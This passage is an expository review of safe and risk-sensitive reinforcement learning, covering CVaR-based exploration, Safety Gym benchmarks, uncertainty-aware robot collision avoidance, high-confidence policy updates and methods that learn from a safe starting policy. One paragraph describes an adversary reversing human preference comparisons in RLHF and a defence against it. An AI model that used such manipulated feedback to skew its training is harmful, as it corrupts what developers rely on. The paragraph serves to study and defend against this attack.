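Keramati and colleagues tackled the problem by changing how the learner explores, making it optimistic about actions it has rarely tried. For an action it has tried n times in a given state, the learner moves a probability of c/√n from the worst returns in its prediction to the best possible return, where the constant c sets the degree of optimism. It then chooses the action whose altered distribution has the highest CVaR.

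This can hide rare disasters for a long time. With c = 1, a learner that correctly predicted a 1% crash risk on route A would still ignore it for the first 10,000 flights, about 100 of which would crash. With c = 0.1, it would ignore the risk for the first 100.

Keramati and colleagues tested the method at α = 25% on simulated machine maintenance, HIV treatment and insulin dosing for diabetes. It generally found good CVaR policies much faster than ε-greedy exploration did. In the diabetes simulator, it also reduced the share of training episodes with dangerously high or low blood sugar, from 11.2% to 4.2% for one simulated patient, from 2.3% to 1.4% for another and from 3.3% to 1.7% for a third. Keramati and colleagues attribute the reduction to faster learning, not to any attempt to avoid danger, and recommend the method where some outcomes are "undesirable but not catastrophic".

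McCarthy and colleagues found that WCSAC can also get stuck. They gave the Guarded Maze a separate cost, with a limit of 5 at α = 5%. The short path cost 2 without the guard and 20 with it, while the long path always cost 4. WCSAC learned the long path in 60% of training runs when the guard was present in 15% of episodes, and in 30% of runs when the guard was present in 10%. In the other runs, it took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long path and therefore explored it too little.

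Their alternative, ORAC, uses a separate exploration policy to collect experience. ORAC also trains several networks to predict costs and rewards. Where the networks disagree, the exploration policy assumes a higher reward and a lower cost than their average prediction. ORAC learned the long path in 100% of runs with the guard at 15% and in 80% with the guard at 10%.

The gains were smaller in more complex tasks. The table shows results for two robot navigation tasks and for a building's energy system that has to cope with power cuts.

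| Task and tail level | Cost limit | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | CVaR cost, WCSAC | CVaR cost, ORAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal, 50% | 10 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| Reaching a goal, 25% | 10 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Pressing buttons, 50% | 10 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| Pressing buttons, 25% | 10 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| Building energy, 5% | 720 | −1417.6 | −1299.3 | 699.7 | 702.8 |

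ORAC earned more reward in four of the five comparisons, but in the navigation tasks the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. At the 25% level in the button task, both methods exceeded the cost limit.

Learning a cautious policy can therefore require taking risks during training. A learner can't learn to prefer the long path without evidence that it works, and one that looks only at bad outcomes may never gather or use that evidence. CeSoR seeks out dangerous conditions, while the method of Keramati and colleagues and ORAC favour actions whose consequences are still unclear. In a simulator, the resulting failures waste little more than computing time. McCarthy and colleagues say that ORAC, like WCSAC, aims for a policy that is safe after training and does not guarantee safe exploration.

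### The methods in 2026

The plain CVaR gradient is still unreliable. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, tested it on deep networks in a similar maze, with α = 10% and batches of 20 episodes, so each update normally used only two episodes. It again failed to learn a reasonable policy.

Their own method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of all the quantiles below α. A learner can improve its quantiles using data from every episode, so they add a gradient for the quantiles to the one for CVaR. The combined method learned the safe path in the maze. They also tested it on a moon-landing game in which the right half of the ground gave unpredictable rewards. It was the only method that ended up landing on the left almost every time. They have not proved that the quantile part converges from an arbitrary starting point.

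Muni and colleagues instead improve a way of computing CVaR policies step by step. In the standard version, from 2011, the learner tracks how its rewards so far compare with a target but receives no feedback until the end of the episode. Their version gives feedback at each step, based on how much the step changes the shortfall from that target. It also finds policies for all tail levels in one run, which the earlier algorithm by Chow and colleagues did incorrectly. The solutions are approximate because the algorithm divides the possible shortfalls into a grid.

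Small tail levels still require a lot of data. Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, studies tasks with a limited number of states and actions. Regret here is the gap between the best possible CVaR and that of the learner's policy, summed over all episodes. Chen proves that the main term in the regret bound for an existing algorithm grows as 1/√α for any distribution of returns, whereas the previous bound this general grew as 1/α. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can improve on 1/√α in the hardest cases, apart from logarithmic factors. When the main term dominates, reaching a given average gap takes about 20 times as many episodes at α = 5% as at α = 100%.

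### Language models

Researchers have also applied risk measures to training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce responses that people prefer. A 2023 method called Safe RLHF adds a separate cost for harmful responses and limits its average. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces this limit with a condition on the whole distribution of costs. The trained model should be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. Developers can give some parts of the distribution more weight to control a broad family of risk measures, including CVaR.

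In the paper's experiments, the resulting models gave less harmful responses than models trained with Safe RLHF or with supervised fine-tuning alone. They also did better on harmlessness tests that differed from the training data, and their helpfulness was competitive with that of the Safe RLHF models.

Human feedback can be mistaken or manipulated, and CVaR can magnify the effect. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) consider an adversary who can reverse up to C human comparisons. In their regret bound, the part due to ordinary learning grows as 1/√α, but the part due to reversed comparisons grows as C/α. An error about the worst episodes can count up to 1/α times as much in CVaR as in the expected return. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in areas where its estimate of the reward is uncertain. This reduced regret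 under four kinds of attack in simulations of small decision problems, not language models.

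## Whether the learning process becomes safer

Most of the evidence so far concerns the policy that a learner ends up with, but a learner can crash hundreds of times before it reaches an excellent policy. Training itself becomes safer only if all three premises of the 2016 proposal hold. Harm must result in low return, the learner must be able to estimate the bad tail of the return distribution before experiencing it, and the learner must apply the same caution to the actions it tries during training.

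### Harm that the return leaves out

In 2019, Dario Amodei, the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), co-wrote a paper that rejects the first premise. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue that methods based only on the return "inappropriately conflate" the requirements of the task with those of safety. They list limits on the variance of the return, minimum returns and risk measures among these methods, and the list covers most of what the 2016 paragraph recommends.

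Proponents of constrained reinforcement learning propose it as the standard approach because it lets the designer state a limit on harm directly. They give two reasons against relying on a single reward. First, the designer must decide how much reward a given amount of danger is worth, and cannot check before training whether a particular penalty will produce the intended level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the learner behaves dangerously, and if it is too large, the learner may learn nothing. Second, a fixed penalty that leads to a safe final policy still does not ensure safety during training.

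Critics object that designers can get cost functions wrong, just as they can reward functions. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with reward functions. They also conjecture that cost functions transfer better between tasks than reward functions. For example, a rule against striking people applies whatever a robot is doing, while a reward for assembling one product may not be useful for assembling another.

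To compare methods, they released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. Eighteen of its environments contain dangers, one for each combination of three robots, three tasks and two densities of danger. The robots are a simple one that turns and moves, a car with two driven wheels and a four-legged walker. The tasks are reaching a goal, pressing buttons and pushing a box. The dangers include hazardous areas, fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at random in every episode, so a learner cannot memorise a safe route. Each step with an unsafe interaction incurs a cost of 1.

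Their measure of harm during training is the cost rate, the total cost divided by the total number of steps. It covers everything the learner did, including its earliest mistakes. They acknowledge that a very long run dilutes early harm, and that a steady trickle of accidents can produce the same cost rate as costs that swing widely.

The table gives their results, averaged over the 18 environments and scaled so that PPO, a standard learner with no cost limit, scores 1. Excess cost is how far the average episode's cost exceeds the limit at the end of training. An adaptive penalty rises while the learner is over the limit and falls while it is under.

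| Learner | Final return | Final excess cost | Cost rate over training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO, no cost limit | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with adaptive penalty | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with adaptive penalty | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO, which recalculates its penalty at every update | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

With adaptive penalties, the excess cost had almost disappeared by the end of training, but the learners still incurred about a quarter of PPO's total training cost. The limit allows some of that cost, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Even so, looking only at the final policies would make training seem safer than it was.

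A defender of risk-sensitive criteria can answer the objection by applying the risk measure to the separate cost. Ray and colleagues themselves name chance constraints and CVaR limits on cost as possible extensions, and WCSAC works this way. They therefore argue against using the return as the only signal, but leave open whether to give bad outcomes extra weight. The first premise can be repaired if the designer can describe the harm well enough to measure it.

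### Disasters that have not happened yet

The second premise is harder to fix. If the delivery helicopter's shortcut past the power lines, route A, ends in a crash on one flight in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the learner has a 90% chance of seeing no crash in 100 flights and a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000. It needs about 3,000 flights for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Until the first crash, every flight on route A returns 10. The average, the minimum and the CVaR at every tail level of the recorded returns are therefore all 10, and the variance is zero. Every criterion in the earlier comparison would choose route A over route B, which always returns 6. Lowering α or raising the variance penalty makes no difference, because the data contain no bad outcomes.

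The true 5% CVaR of route A is 10 − 210 × 0.001/0.05 = 5.8, so a learner that knew the crash probability would choose route B. A learner that estimates the CVaR from its own flights has to crash at least once to find this out. If its first crash comes after more than 1,050 flights, its estimate is still above 6 and it keeps flying past the power lines.

García and Fernández reached a similar conclusion about the methods they surveyed. They list as a drawback of both worst-case and risk-sensitive criteria that the learner does not detect risky situations early in training. With most of these methods, which aim for a safe final policy, the learner visits dangerous situations repeatedly until its estimate of the criterion is accurate, and only then avoids them. García and Fernández view constrained criteria more favorably because these can confine exploration to policies that meet the constraints,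 but they warn that many constrained problems are computationally intractable.

The survey also states that a learner in a high-risk environment cannot avoid all harm without knowledge from outside its own experience. A simulator can supply this knowledge by making rare events common, as in CeSoR, or a teacher can supply it by taking over when the learner reaches an unfamiliar state.

The learner could also account for its uncertainty about the crash rate. After 100 flights without a crash, the highest crash rate compatible with the data at 95% confidence is about 3%. At that rate, the 5% CVaR of route A would be −116. A learner that assumed the highest crash rate it could not rule out would avoid the power lines from the start.

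### Aversion to the unknown

The third premise fails for a learner that explores at random, because ε-greedy exploration takes the same share of random actions whatever the objective. Optimistic methods, such as ORAC, deliberately violate it. The premise is most plausible for a learner that is averse to its own model uncertainty, since that uncertainty is usually greatest in states it has not visited.

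Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, built such a learner with the two tools that the 2016 paragraph cites, bootstrapped networks and dropout. Their robot steers by camera. At each step it considers a fixed set of manoeuvres, predicts how likely each is to end in a collision, and starts on the one with the lowest cost. An ensemble of networks makes the prediction, 50 of them in simulation and five on the real robots. Each network trains on a different random resample of the robot's experience and outputs a collision score f. The predicted probability is

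P = L(mean of f + λ · standard deviation of f)

where L(y) = 1/(1 + e^(−y)) converts any score into a number between 0 and 1. With λ at 0 the robot uses only the average score. A positive λ raises the prediction wherever the networks disagree. For example, an average score of −3 corresponds to a probability of 5%. If the standard deviation is 2 and λ is also 2, the prediction becomes 73%. When further experience has reduced the standard deviation to 0.2, it drops to 7%.

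Kahn and colleagues add the standard deviation before applying L because converting scores to probabilities can hide disagreement. Scores of −5 and −15 are far apart, but both correspond to probabilities below 1%.

The penalty for a manoeuvre includes this probability multiplied by the square of the robot's speed. The robot therefore slows down in unfamiliar surroundings, and any collisions there are gentle. The networks learn from these collisions what an obstacle looks like, and the robot speeds up as their predictions come to agree.

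In simulation, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) had to fly past a cylinder at 0.5 metres per second. With λ at 0, it approached the target speed but crashed at high speed during training. With a positive λ, it crashed at lower speeds. Too large a λ delayed learning and reduced final performance.

To test whether the quadrotor was safer merely because it was more cautious everywhere, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not make the drone safer and made it worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer but greatly reduced performance. The benefit therefore seems to come from being cautious in the right places. Raising the penalty for a collision, without the uncertainty term, also did not reduce crashes. This is a difficulty for the 2016 proposal, because it suggests that weighting a bad outcome more heavily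 does little for a learner that cannot yet predict it.

They then tried two real machines:

- **Quadrotor.** The drone had to fly round an obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. It started with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes. During training a pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the learner counted this as a collision. Over five repetitions, the drone had substantially fewer collisions with λ at 2 than at 0, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to approach the target speed and its final performance was worse.
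- **Model car.** The car could hit obstacles at full speed. With λ at 1 it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second and did about as well at its task. There were only two runs at each setting, so this is weak evidence.

The method relies on slow collisions being harmless, a fact the designers knew in advance and built into the cost function. Some accidents have no harmless version to learn from. The method also depends on good uncertainty estimates. Kahn and colleagues warn that a robot with overconfident networks may have catastrophic failures, while one whose networks are too unsure will be "perpetually scared". They suggest that excessive uncertainty may be one reason for the real quadrotor's weaker final performance.

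*SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) applies similar pessimism to the policy's parameters. Before each update, the method shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces estimated performance, computes the gradient for this worse policy, and uses that gradient to update the original one. If uncertainty about the parameters follows a normal distribution, the shifted policy is the most likely one with estimated performance at or below some low percentile. The learner is then improving a pessimistic estimate of its performance. In a simplified case, rare actions with bad results change the policy more than they would in an ordinary update, and rare actions with good results change it less.

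Mani and colleagues added SHAPO to several existing constrained learners and tested them on two Safety Gym tasks and two simulated walking robots, with five runs each. They measured harm during training as the cost rate in Safety Gym and the total number of falls for the walkers. SHAPO improved safety, performance or both in all four tasks, and made episodes with very high costs rarer.

SHAPO does not need a safe policy to start from. Its learners begin with random behaviour, so it reduces harm during training but does not prevent all of it. The standard version uses a shift of fixed size, which, according to Mani and colleagues' own analysis, makes the learner more pessimistic as it gathers data. The learner is therefore least pessimistic at the start, when it has the least data. A version with constant pessimism also did better than the unmodified learner.

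### Updates that wait for evidence

The last sentence of the 2016 paragraph, on policy updates that are "good with high probability", suggests a safeguard that applies when the learner changes policy. The learner collects episodes with its current policy, builds new candidates from some of them, and uses the rest to evaluate the candidates without running them. Under a typical rule, described in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the learner adopts the candidate with the highest lower confidence bound, or keeps the current policy if no bound exceeds the current policy's value. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) uses a similar rule for self-driving cars, with each adopted policy becoming the baseline for the next.

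The learner then runs a new policy only after it has passed a test. The strength of the guarantee depends on how the learner calculates the bound. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls an algorithm semi-safe if keeping the probability of proposing a bad policy within the chosen limit, δ, depends on "a false but reasonable assumption". *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) chooses a semi-safe test because it performs well and is quick to compute. The test assumes that the average of the reweighted returns is normally distributed, which is doubtful when a few episodes carry very large weights.

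Repeated policy updates weaken the guarantee further. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* originally stated that the probability of accepting a bad policy over k rounds was at most 2δ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ. With δ at 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything, although Thomas notes that the true probability may be lower. To keep the total at 5% over 100 rounds, a designer relying on this bound would have to set δ at 0.05%, and each update would need more evidence.

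Strict tests also slow progress. In the mountain car experiments in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, most candidate policies were good, so less strict settings led to more improvement. The standard reweighting method led to less improvement than the paper's own method because it could not accept policies that differed much from the current one.

High-confidence updates make one part of learning safer, because they stop the learner from switching to a worse policy on little evidence. But their floor is on the expected return, so Ray and colleagues' objection applies to them too. They also need an acceptable policy to collect the first episodes.

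### Learning from a safe starting point

Several papers from 2026 build such outside knowledge into the method. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, assume that doing nothing is always safe. They study a bandit problem, in which each choice affects the immediate reward but not the next situation. In each round the learner sees an input and either abstains, which earns 0, or commits to an existing policy, whose reward is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. Committing is worthwhile on familiar inputs, and its reward changes gradually as inputs become less familiar.

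They prove two negative results about regret, the reward lost relative to the best possible choices. If inputs can be unfamiliar enough, an algorithm that always commits in the first round can have infinite expected regret. But caution cannot help if every input is very unfamiliar, because committing might be beneficial or disastrous and the learner can't find out which by abstaining. It must therefore either risk the disaster or give up the benefit for good.

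Their algorithm draws a trusted region around the familiar inputs and always abstains outside it. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each one until the data show that committing there does harm. If inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the average regret per round tends to zero over long runs, though progress can be very slow when inputs have many dimensions. The result doesn't carry over directly to the helicopter, because it cannot safely do nothing in mid-air.

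*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) replaces abstention with a cautious policy from a simulator or recorded data. Before each action, its algorithm, SOOPER, adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the learner takes the action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the total is within the budget, the learner takes the action; otherwise, the cautious policy takes over immediately.

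SOOPER also avoids the conflict between caution and learning by planning optimistically inside a learned model of the environment, where mistakes do no damage, and applying pessimism only when it acts in the real environment. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, although this does not limit the cost of the worst episodes. The proof assumes that the starting policy is safe, the model's uncertainty estimates are reliable and the environment behaves smoothly.

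In simulation, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks with altered dynamics, and it performed about as well as or better than every other method that kept to the limit. Wendl and colleagues also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five runs, the car stayed within the limit throughout training and ended with about twice the reward of its starting policy.

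In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) set the stricter requirement that the learner never visit an unsafe state during training. They object that CVaR and constrained methods typically still allow such visits. Their method collects all its data with a separate behaviour policy, which they assume stays among safe states. This policy need not be good at the task, but it has to vary its actions enough for the learner to find improvements.

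A learner that has never seen an unsafe state may overrate the actions that lead to one. Lim and colleagues therefore penalise it for departing from the behaviour policy, which collected its data. On FrozenLake, a grid of 16 squares with holes to avoid, the learner found a better policy than the behaviour policy. On CartPole, where it had to balance a pole on a cart, it matched or beat most other methods in the easier settings. In the most restricted settings, where it had only an imperfect estimate of the behaviour policy, it was too cautious and performed poorly.
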